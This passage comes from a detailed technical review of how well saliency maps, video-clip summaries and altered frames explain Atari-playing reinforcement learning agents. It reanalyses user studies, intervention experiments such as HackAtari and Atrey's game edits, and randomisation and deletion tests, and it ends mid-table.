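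Participants played the game themselves and passed a quiz on the rules. The groups with saliency maps also had to pass a quiz on how to read them. They then completed two tasks:

- For each agent, they watched the video, described the agent's strategy in writing, and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six.
- For each pair of agents, they watched both videos and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. The right answer was the agent with the higher average score in its recording.

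Before the study, two of the researchers decided which objects were the right choices for each agent. Pac-Man was right for all three, because they considered its position the agents' main source of information. The power pill was also right for the power pill agent, blue ghosts for the regular agent, and both kinds of ghost for the fear-ghosts agent. Each right choice earned a point, for a maximum of 7 across the three agents, and each wrong choice lost half a point or a whole point.

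### The effect of clips and the effect of maps

| Average result | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming objects (maximum 7) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Right choice between two agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after describing the agents (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Huber and colleagues measured effects with the rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. An effect of 0.34 means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the first group scores higher 67 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. They give only p-values for some comparisons, and the effect sizes marked "about" below are rough conversions from those p-values.

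| Comparison | Naming objects | Choosing between agents | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected against random clips, no maps | 0.34 (p = 0.008) | 0.30 (p = 0.014) | 0.29 (p = 0.021) |
| Selected against random clips, with maps | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.13 (p = 0.18) | 0.27 (p = 0.035) |
| Maps against no maps, random clips | about −0.25 (p = 0.965) | 0.21 (p = 0.062) | about −0.06 (p = 0.677) |
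| Maps against no maps, selected clips | about 0 (p = 0.514) | about 0.07 (p = 0.307) | about −0.08 (p = 0.710) |

People who saw the selected clips were better at naming objects, with or without saliency maps, and were more satisfied. Without maps, they also chose the better agent more often than people who saw random clips. People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent 54 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

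None of the effects of the saliency maps was significant. Huber and colleagues call the results for maps mixed and point to two favourable trends. The result for choosing between agents with random clips was 65 per cent with maps and 54 per cent without, and the average score for written descriptions of the selected clips was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (effect size 0.195, p = 0.088).

However, the tests were one-sided. They checked only whether the first group did better, so a p-value near 1 suggests that it did worse. When people saw random clips, adding the maps halved their score for naming objects. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07 for this drop, compared with 0.12 and 0.18 for the two favourable trends. The evidence that maps did harm in one condition is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that they helped in either of the others, though all three results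 could be due to chance.

The maps might have lowered the score by leading participants to choose pellets, which lost them points for every agent. The green area covered Pac-Man's neighbourhood, which in a random clip often contains little besides pellets. The paper doesn't report the choices in enough detail to check this.

The trends are also inconsistent. Among people who saw random clips, saliency maps seemed to help on one task and hurt on the other, though they should have helped on both if they compensate for uninformative clips. The researchers did not test whether the effect of the maps depended on the kind of clip, and groups of about 32 people are small for such a test. The 95 per cent interval for any comparison in the table extends nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the study can't exclude a moderate benefit of maps.

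### What the written descriptions rewarded

The improvement in the written descriptions resembles a trend that Anderson and colleagues found for saliency maps in the strategy-game experiment (p = 0.086). Huber and colleagues see the agreement as encouraging, and both results are compatible with a small benefit. But the strategy-game p-value came from a two-sided test, so the Ms. Pac-Man result is weaker evidence despite its similar p-value.

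Participants who had seen the maps scored higher mainly because they were more likely to write that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. The marking scheme gave a point for this with each of the three agents, so a participant could earn three points by reporting where the green patch was. Reward bars had a similar advantage under the strategy game's marking scheme.

The claim that these agents relied mostly on Pac-Man's surroundings is surely true in part, because any agent needs to know its own position in the maze. But the evidence for it seems to come from the maps, and the ordinary version of relevance propagation highlighted almost every object. Although the researchers wrote down the right answers before the study and so couldn't adjust them to fit the results, they don't describe an independent test of those answers, such as moving a distant ghost and checking whether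 the agent changed its move. So it is less certain that what people clearly learned from the maps was true of the agents.

The groups with selected clips identified the agent's goal more often, both when choosing objects and in their written answers. One participant in these groups wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" Huber and colleagues conclude that saliency maps help people see what information an agent uses, while well-chosen clips help them see its goal. The conclusion about clips has much stronger support.

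### Why clips may matter more than heatmaps

A random clip often shows Ms. Pac-Man eating pellets in a quiet corridor, which all three agents do. The agents differ when a ghost approaches or a power pill is within reach. A heatmap can't show how an agent reacts to a ghost if there is no ghost in the clip. The selected clips contained more moments with a ghost or power pill nearby, and they showed what the agent did as well as what was on the screen.

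A highlighted ghost on one of these maps could also mean that the agent is either fleeing the ghost or chasing it. A clip of Pac-Man turning around and running away immediately shows which. If the maps of all three agents mostly highlight Pac-Man's surroundings, they do little to help people tell the agents apart, even if they are accurate.

The selection of clips also contained information about the agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV uses an agent's action values to find the moments when its choice of action matters most, so people who saw the selected clips received an explanation, although it looked like an ordinary video. The comparison was therefore between two kinds of explanation, one of which required no training to understand.

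The maps were harder to read. The videos ran at 30 frames per second and the agent made a new decision every four frames, so a clip of 21 decisions lasted just under three seconds, and the green highlighting moved throughout. Participants could pause, and the researchers blended successive maps to reduce flicker, but one participant still found the highlighting difficult to see. In the groups with maps, participants mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their descriptions. They mentioned it even less when choosing between agents, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement on that task to the maps.

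In pilot studies, several people also wrongly concluded that an agent was good because its attention was spread over many areas, which they took to mean that it was considering more information. According to Huber and colleagues, its attention was spread out because it had not yet learned what was important. Even an accurate map can mislead someone who has no experience of how trained and untrained networks differ.

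The evidence that selected clips help comes from a small set of videos. The researchers made ten sets of random clips so that an unusually good or bad set would not distort the results, but everyone shown selected clips saw the same five clips of each agent. Those clips could have been unusually informative. An earlier experiment that Huber and colleagues summarise makes this less likely. In two rounds, 88 people compared other Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for different lengths of time. They identified the better agent more often with clips chosen by the original algorithm or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random ones.

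This result affects how to interpret other studies, because researchers who show people a saliency map have already chosen which moment it explains. If that moment happens to be informative, people may do well for reasons that have little to do with the heatmap. Iyer and colleagues found a similar dependence on the clip, with accuracy varying far more between their ten trials than between screenshots and maps.

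### Altered frames instead of heatmaps

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* kept the selected clips but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars because the maps had given disappointing results. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues showed no group saliency maps and instead used altered frames, like those that helped people find the flawed Space Invaders agent.

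The study again used three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. Everyone saw five still frames of each agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. A control group saw only these frames. Another group could move a slider to turn each frame into an altered version made with Olson and colleagues' method, and a third group saw versions made with the new method. Participants named up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent and earned one point per agent if they were right.

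The control group scored an average of 0.80 out of 3, the group with the older altered frames 1.18, and the group with the new ones 1.65. The difference between the new frames and the control group was large (effect size 0.48, p = 0.001), but it may be somewhat exaggerated. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded seven from the group with the new frames but none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered frames, which could not apply to the control group, so the group with the new frames was screened for effort in a way the control group was not.

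Huber and colleagues think the altered frames didn't help people choose the better agent for a task because that choice requires knowing the game as well as the agent. An aggressive agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

The control group, which received no explanation, was also the most satisfied. It rated its material 3.77 out of 5 after the naming task, compared with 3.20 for the older altered frames. The researchers had predicted that the new frames would be more satisfying than no explanation, but their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.996, which is strong evidence of the opposite. The people who learned the most about the agents were less satisfied than the control group. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered frames.

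Huber and colleagues informally compare altered frames with the saliency maps of 2021. They write that people reached 37 per cent of the maximum score with saliency maps and 50 per cent with altered frames, though the average for altered frames, 1.65 out of 3, is 55 per cent. The two studies had different agents, scoring rules and participants, so comparing these percentages shows little. It is fairer to compare each explanation with its own control group. With selected clips, saliency maps raised the score by less than one percentage point of the maximum, while altered frames raised it by 28 percentage points. This suggests that altered frames are more useful for identifying what matters to an agent, but only an experiment with both could establish that.

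### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested a saliency map directly against other explanations in their 2025 goal-identification study. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals: eating pellets, eating power pills and blue ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each question showed one frame with an explanation. The saliency map came from SARFA, the method that had given the best results with chess players.

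| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video clip from a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Chart and description of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% |

Participants did almost exactly as well with saliency maps as they would have by guessing. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with a map. If everyone had guessed, about 68 would have got at least one right and about five would have got three or four right. The actual numbers were 67 and five. With 400 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of correct answers runs from roughly 19 to 27 per cent, so the results, unlike those of the earlier studies, rule out more than a very small benefit on this task.

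For each of the four goals, the most common answer with a saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues see this as a sign that people and networks consistently disagree about which features matter for a goal, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. If people were guessing and had no favourite answer, there would still be a nearly one in three chance that the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. The most striking case is the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified as the pellet-eater in 37 out of 100 answers. One figure of that size is not very surprising either, given how many combinations of true and chosen goals there are.

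The task was hard because a SARFA map marks what favours the agent's next move, but a still picture doesn't show where Pac-Man is about to go. Knowing the next move wasn't enough on its own either, since people who read a sentence describing it did little better than chance. Nobody saw the map and the sentence together, though the two might have complemented each other.

People were much more confident than their results justified. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table combines the two lowest levels into one group and the two highest into another.

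| Confidence in the answer | With saliency maps: answers | Correct | With video clips: answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 17.5% | 37 | 37.8% |
| Neutral | 115 | 25.2% | 92 | 48.9% |
| High | 188 | 23.9% | 271 | 56.8% |

People shown saliency maps were confident in nearly half of their answers, but fewer than a quarter of those confident answers were right. Towers and colleagues describe the accuracy of the unconfident answers as significantly lower than the rest, but a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.16, so confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. With video clips, more confident people were right more often, though they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. With sentences describing the next action, very confident answers were right less often (20.8 per cent) than unconfident ones (28.6 per cent).

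The overall ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated the saliency maps above the reward charts for ease of use and understanding, but they identified the goal more often with the charts. Much of the charts' advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the sign alone, and they did so 50.5 per cent of the time. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

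Several participants said they found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the researchers would now spend more time on the descriptions. They also note that the agents sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly, which would make any explanation harder to interpret. More practice might have helped, as it seemed to in the matching task of Iyer and colleagues. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar standard to explanations in words, scoring those of a Pac-Man agent partly on whether they correctly identify what it is pursuing or avoiding.

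The success of the video clips agrees with the 2021 study, since in both cases people learned most by watching what the agent did at a relevant moment. But a clip shows far more of the agent's behaviour than a single frame does, so the gap between 53.0 and 22.5 per cent can't be attributed to the heatmap alone. A comparison is still needed between people who see the clip and people who see the same clip with a saliency map.

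## Testing readings of saliency maps by changing the game

Participants in a user study can only look at a saliency map and guess what it means. Researchers can test such a guess because they control the game. For example, if they think an agent watches for enemies that come close, they can move an enemy closer and see how the agent's actions and saliency map change.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

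Atrey and colleagues first checked how often researchers had run such tests. Among 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps, they found 11 that used these maps as evidence about an agent. These papers made 46 claims. In all 46, they treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. They gave further experimental support for only three of the claims.

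Two of the three cases came from Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. They put an extra pellet beside the agent's usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. They also inverted a triangular formation of aliens in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the far left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent steering a submarine in Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

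Yang and colleagues (2018) made 17 of the 46 claims listed in the appendix, and Greydanus and colleagues made eight. Because more than half the claims come from these two papers, the survey strongly reflects the habits of a few research groups. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim, which is still few but less striking than three of 46 claims. Some of the untested claims may also be true.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly overtaken enough cars, citing the bright area's move from the cars to the counter. The shift is observable, but it is unclear what result would show that the agent was not celebrating. Another paper claimed that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this claim unfalsifiable, which seems a little harsh, because someone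 could replace the diver with an enemy and check whether the agent's action probabilities stay the same. However, the original claim doesn't specify any such result.

### Turning a bright patch into a testable claim

To make claims easier to test, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

$X$ is a set of things in the game, such as the bricks in Breakout. $R$ is what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and $B$ is the behaviour that follows. Writing a claim this way separates what the map shows, which is only $X$, from what the researcher adds. Anyone can observe $B$ by watching the agent play, but $R$ is a guess about what happens inside the network.

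The next step is to change the game in a way that should leave $R$ intact and see whether the saliency of $X$ stays the same. Blurring a frame doesn't change the game's state, so Atrey and colleagues changed the state, for example by moving a brick, and had the game draw the new frame. They used *Toybox* (2019), a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state researchers can edit. The network then receives a frame that the game could draw, though that frame may not have appeared in training.

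Changing the state can change more than the researcher intends. For example, moving the player closer to one enemy to test how that distance affects an agent also changes the player's position in the maze and distance from every other enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They prefer changes that keep the concept in question the same, such as mirroring a scene from left to right.

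The researchers applied the method to one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Both agents had standard networks without memory, and the researchers made gradient, blur and object maps for each. They chose their claims after watching the maps over several games and noting "atypical, interesting or popular" behaviour. The three cases are therefore examples of the method and don't retest the 46 published claims, most of which concerned other agents.

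### The tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player who opens a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, can send the ball through it to bounce between the ceiling and the top bricks, which scores quickly. Strong agents often do this, and the tunnel is often bright on their saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues saw their critic's map light up at the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stay lit there for the next 70. They wrote that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

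Atrey and colleagues restate the popular explanation in their standard form: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to hit the ball toward it. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

Mirroring the bricks moved the tunnel to the other side of the screen, but the pattern of brightness did not move with it. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. Sliding the bricks sideways made the tunnel fainter as it moved left and brighter as it moved right, where the paddle was. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not make the pattern symmetrical either.

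This is good evidence that the agent had no general concept of a tunnel that lit up the map wherever a tunnel appeared. But the agent might still have aimed at the original tunnel. A standard network need not treat the left and right sides alike. Its early layers apply the same filters everywhere, but its later layers have separate weights for each part of the picture. An agent that always digs on one side also gets little practice with tunnels on the other. Atrey and colleagues write that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" under such changes. A sensible human player's policy would be, but the test had to establish whether the agent's was too.

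The test also left out the last part of the claim, because Atrey and colleagues report how bright the tunnel was after each change but not where the agent sent the ball. The map would have been wrong if the agent had kept aiming at the moved tunnel while the map went dark, and right if the agent had stopped aiming there.

In one of the surveyed papers, Nikulin and colleagues had already offered a rival explanation. They speculated that their agent had no idea of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". Both explanations predict a bright patch at the gap in an ordinary game. It would help to tell the two apart if researchers gave an agent a ready-made tunnel in a place where it had never hit a brick and recorded its shots.

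### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the agent must travel every passage of a maze without meeting an enemy. The map nearly always highlighted the agent's own character, but it often highlighted the score display just as brightly. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. The game is deterministic, so if the agent follows the same path each time, a given score always comes up at the same place.

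They altered the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times, for up to 1,000 time steps. They then compared how much the agent's reward and the saliency of the score display differed from normal play.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps | Correlation, gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
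| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3000 and counted down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes harmed the agent's play to varying degrees, often because the agent died early. The display's saliency changed over time much as it did in normal play. For the object maps, the strongest correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward was 0.274, so changes in saliency account for at most about 7.5 per cent of the variance in the change in reward.

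Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for the object maps are insignificant for all but one of the changes, but their table shows the opposite, with three of the four p-values below 0.001. Neither version means much. The p-values are consistent with a sample size of 1,000, the number of time steps, but successive steps are far from independent because the reward accumulates. The researchers also set saliency to zero once an agent had died and carried its last reward forward, which by itself tends to make the two measures fall together. Their argument depends on the correlations being weak, and they are weak whether or not they are significant.

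More importantly, changing the score display made the agent play worse, so the saliency map had correctly marked the display as important. The display does not affect the enemies or the maze, and a human player could ignore it.

The map did not show how the agent used the score because of how the formula computes saliency. Suppose the agent turns left when the display shows 40 and right when it shows 90. Its logits for "left" and "right" are 2 and 0 at 40, 0 and 2 at 90, and 1 and 1 when the display is blurred. The blur formula gives the display a saliency of 1 at both scores, although the agent turns in opposite directions. It is therefore quite normal for the saliency of a cue that an agent uses all the time to stay steady while the agent's behaviour changes.

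It remains unclear whether this agent used the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues single out two changes as harmful to play, the ones that made the score jump around. But an agent that used the score to track its place on the route should also get lost when the score never changes. Some of the damage may have come from unfamiliar images, especially in the version where the score started at 3000.

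### The distance to an enemy

In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player. The claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. In the table, a negative correlation means nearer enemies were brighter, which is consistent with the claim, and a dagger marks a p-value below 0.05.

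| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204† | −0.126† |
| 2 | about −0.03 | 0.039 | −0.191† | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119† | −0.022 | −0.283† | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275† | −0.028 | −0.320† | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217† | 0.032 |

The paper reports −0.298 for the second enemy on the object maps, with a p-value of 0.35. These values can't both be right for 1,000 frames, and a misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch.

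Nearer enemies were not consistently brighter in the object maps. Two of the five enemies showed weak but statistically significant correlations between saliency and distance, but in opposite directions. Enemy 4 was brighter when it was near, and enemy 3 was brighter when it was far away. Atrey and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say it is clear from the object maps that saliency and distance are not correlated.

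They say the same about the blur maps, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. All five enemies were significantly brighter when nearer, with distance accounting for about 4 to 10 per cent of the variation in brightness. The p-values exaggerate the certainty because successive frames resemble each other, but all five correlations are in the same direction. A viewer who thought that nearby enemies lit up in the blur maps would have noticed a real pattern.

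When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations almost disappeared, except for enemy 1 on the blur maps. But the measurements were probably too imprecise to show that the correlations in normal play weren't causal. In normal play, saliency on the blur maps fell by between 0.04 and 0.10 for each unit of distance. For the moved enemies, the published slopes and p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, so an effect as large as the one in normal play could easily have gone unnoticed. The object maps have the same problem. For the gradient maps, the paper reports a correlation of exactly zero with a p-value of zero for every enemy, which is impossible and suggests that the calculation failed or the saliency never varied.

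Distance is also a crude measure of danger. An enemy two steps away may be moving away, while one further off may be about to block the only exit. So an agent could avoid enemies well without its saliency map getting brighter each time one came near. Atrey and colleagues did not report whether this agent dodged the enemies they moved towards it.

### A wrong map or a wrong reading

A saliency map is wrong if it highlights something that doesn't affect the agent's choice, or fails to highlight something that does. To find such errors, researchers need to change the object and see whether the agent acts differently. A person can also misread an accurate map by inferring a rule or purpose that the agent doesn't have. Atrey and colleagues mostly changed an object and looked at how the map changed, so their experiments are better at exposing misreadings than errors in the maps themselves.

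In Breakout, the map may have correctly shown that the agent treats the left and right sides of the screen differently. The mistake was to suppose that a bright tunnel on the map meant the agent could recognise tunnels in general. In the Amidar score experiment, which did measure the agent's play, the map was consistent with the result. The maps of the enemies are harder to judge, because the object maps and blur maps of the same agent differed, and either might be accurate about what it measures.

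Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". This is good advice, because in all three cases an idea drawn from the map sounded obvious, but the experiment either contradicted it or didn't settle it. A map takes seconds to produce, and researchers lose little by treating it as a source of ideas until someone has run a test.

They also write that maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and agent behavior". The evidence for this is weaker. In one of the three cases, the map highlighted the score display, a semantic concept that did influence the agent's behaviour. That success doesn't make the maps trustworthy, but the cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often maps fail. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three cases with other agents.

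Calling saliency maps exploratory also assumes that they lead researchers to the right hypotheses. A dark region gives researchers no hypothesis to test, and they may be less likely to test a region that looks sensible. Both problems arise in Pong.

### What Pong agents follow

After watching their Pong agent play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They changed their minds when they saw that the saliency map did not highlight the approaching ball, which they took as a sign that the agent had memorised a routine.

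The dark ball is weaker evidence that the agent was ignoring the ball than it seems, because the blur left the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. Greydanus and colleagues also measured how the policy changed when they shrank the contents of the memory by 1 per cent. It changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, so the agent may have been relying on its memory of the ball at about the time when the ball looked unimportant. They call this result preliminary and add that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

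Once the agent had hit a winning shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues say this makes sense because neither paddle can change the outcome any more. But that also means the agent's next move can't change it. The ball is still relevant to the critic, which predicts the outcome of the point. For the actor, a bright ball shows only that the logits changed when the choice of action made no difference.

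The saliency maps of the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agents had failed with the opponent hidden, which suggested that they followed its paddle instead of the ball, although the unfamiliar picture may have contributed to the failure. A second version of the game largely avoids this problem by keeping the opponent on the screen but freezing it from when it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. Every object looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is while the agent prepares to hit it.

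Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, describe how they made this version and many others. The code of the original games is not public, so they change values in a game's memory as it runs. They first have to work out which values to change. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and the game overwrites any change to one of them. Their first collection had 50 variations of 16 games. The table shows average scores for five of them, from agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm.

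| Game and change | Agent, normal game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, normal game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2312 | 456 | 2228 | 4592 | 6149 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3480 | 0 | 0 | 7320 | 50,000 |
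| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1838 | 0 | 0 | 2344 | 12,200 |

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. The agent won comfortably on the original version but lost badly on the changed one, where random play scored −20.1. An agent trained on the changed version scored 18.1, so the change did not make the game too hard to learn. People played both versions poorly and hardly noticed the difference. The original agent played the changed version about as well as they did, so it had kept some of its skill. The human averages are rough because some come from as few as three players.

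The results with the frozen opponent are strong evidence that these agents depended on how the opponent moved. They are weaker evidence that the agents tracked its paddle, because freezing the opponent also changes where it starts its next move. That alters the rally, which might be enough to make an agent with a memorised routine fail. In the first Pong study, however, the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which would quickly have disrupted a fixed series of moves. The decision tree from that study also explicitly used the opponent's paddle, though the tree belonged to a different agent. A more direct test would move only the opponent's paddle in a single frame and check whether the agent chooses a different action.

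Greydanus and colleagues may well have been right that their agent had overfit to its opponent, but they and the later researchers propose different mechanisms. Hiding the opponent while it plays as before could help distinguish them. An agent playing a memorised routine should cope fairly well, whereas one following the opponent's paddle should fail. No one appears to have tried this on the Greydanus agent. That agent also had a different kind of network from the later ones, so the contrast between the maps doesn't show that either was wrong.

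The maps in the later Pong studies correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent, but gave viewers no reason to be suspicious. Delfosse and colleagues describe such maps as "luring external observers" into thinking that the agent understands the game. They also point out that a map shows that something matters without showing why, which follows from how the maps work. They did not test their claim about observers by showing the maps to participants.

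Delfosse and colleagues also point to CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agents learned to run to the end, and when other researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran to the end. Delfosse and colleagues say that saliency maps are not enough to detect this kind of mistake, because the coin and the end of the level were in the same place during training.

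### Easier games and lower scores

An agent may score lower on a changed game because the game has become harder rather than because the agent relied on the wrong cue. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrate on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. If people maintain their scores and an agent doesn't, added difficulty is unlikely to explain the agent's drop. By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

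Online participants who were not expert players each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a version with one change for another 15. Their scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The trained agents mostly did much worse on the changed versions. Even IMPALA, which did best among the ordinary deep networks, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Most of the agents came from public collections, so the problem isn't limited to networks the researchers trained themselves.

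The comparison somewhat favors people, because they always played the changed version last, after more practice, and could keep learning as they played. The agents' networks stayed fixed. Practice and learning may explain part of the human improvement, but they don't explain why the agents got so much worse. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.

A larger problem is that making a game easier can remove the agent's source of points. The goal in Kangaroo is to climb to a captured joey, but agents learn to punch monkeys because that earns far more points. Without the monkeys, the agent in the 2024 study scored nothing. An agent trained on the version without monkeys also scored nothing, because it never got far enough to earn a reward. The first agent's zero shows that it hadn't learned to reach the joey, not that it misread the screen. A saliency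 map that highlighted the monkeys in the normal game would have been accurate.

Blüml and colleagues argue that changing the game is the only way to show explicitly that such agents rely on shortcuts. They have a good case when the aim is to confirm a suspicion about a deep network, but in Pong researchers first suspected a shortcut from reading a decision tree, and the changed games then supported the suspicion. Researchers still have to decide which of the many possible changes to try. The HackAtari papers report scores, whereas Atrey and colleagues tracked saliency. Recording both while the opponent in Pong freezes would show whether the map shows any sign that the agent's usual cue has stopped working.

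## Testing saliency maps without human readers

Atrey and colleagues tested interpretations of saliency maps by changing the game, which requires a specific claim to test and a game that researchers can edit. Automated tests, which require neither, alter the network or the screen in a fixed way, compute a score and repeat this for thousands of frames. Nobody has to interpret the maps, so a method can't score well just because its maps look convincing.

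### Replacing what the network has learned

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a randomisation test for saliency maps of image classifiers. The test replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it learned in training, with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change completely. If the map stays much the same, it must come mainly from the picture or from the way the method works. Some saliency methods failed this test.

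To run the test, researchers make a saliency map of one frame, randomise the network's output layer and make a new map of the same frame. They then randomise the layer before it as well, and continue back through the network until no learned weights remain, making a new map at each stage. They measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by checking whether both rank the pixels in the same order.

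Huber, Limmer and André ran this test in *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents*, which first appeared in 2021. They used 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games. For most of the perturbation methods they tried, the maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient methods in earlier work.

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did worse. Its maps depended little on the output layer, which turns the network's internal description of the frame into scores for the actions. The formula suggests a reason. Write $\Delta h$ for the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ for the weights of the output layer. The action scores then change by $W\Delta h$. If the weights in $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, the average saliency is

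$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

The sum of squared changes over all the actions depends mostly on how much the blur disturbs the hidden layer, so much of the saliency map survives even when the output weights are meaningless. A formula that uses only the chosen action's score is more sensitive to the weights, because two equally large disturbances can change that score in opposite directions.

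Huber, Limmer and André found that replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. When they instead measured only the fall in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the output layer. They think this supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the blur method counts changes in every action. But the new formula also drops the squares and keeps the direction of each change, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

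Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that highlighted the least important pixels would also depend on the weights.

The test has also led to a dispute about guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes the derivative back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that its maps work like an edge detector and don't show what an image classifier has learned. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) argue that this conclusion does not apply to agents. They compared six methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients were very noisy, while guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps.

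Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence comes from a Seaquest agent that stayed at one depth and shot at whatever appeared there. Guided backpropagation marked a fish at that depth more strongly than fish elsewhere, whereas a simple edge detector should mark similar fish alike. The maps also helped the researchers find two programming errors in a network that scored well despite them. The maps therefore probably contain information about what the network learned, but the researchers judged them by eye and report no randomisation test, which is the obvious way to settle the dispute over whether they do.

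They also expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish that an agent was about to avoid or attack, but they found no visible connection between its maps and the action the agent chose.

### Deleting and restoring parts of the screen

The deletion test checks whether the brightest parts of a map matter most to the agent's output. Researchers remove the most salient part of the screen, run the network again and record the score of the action it originally chose. They then remove the next most salient part as well, and so on until nothing is left. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly.

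In an invented example, a Breakout agent chooses "left" with a score of 10. Map A ranks the ball first, then the paddle, the bricks and the score display. Map B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Regions deleted | Map A deletes | Score for "left" | Map B deletes | Score for "left" |
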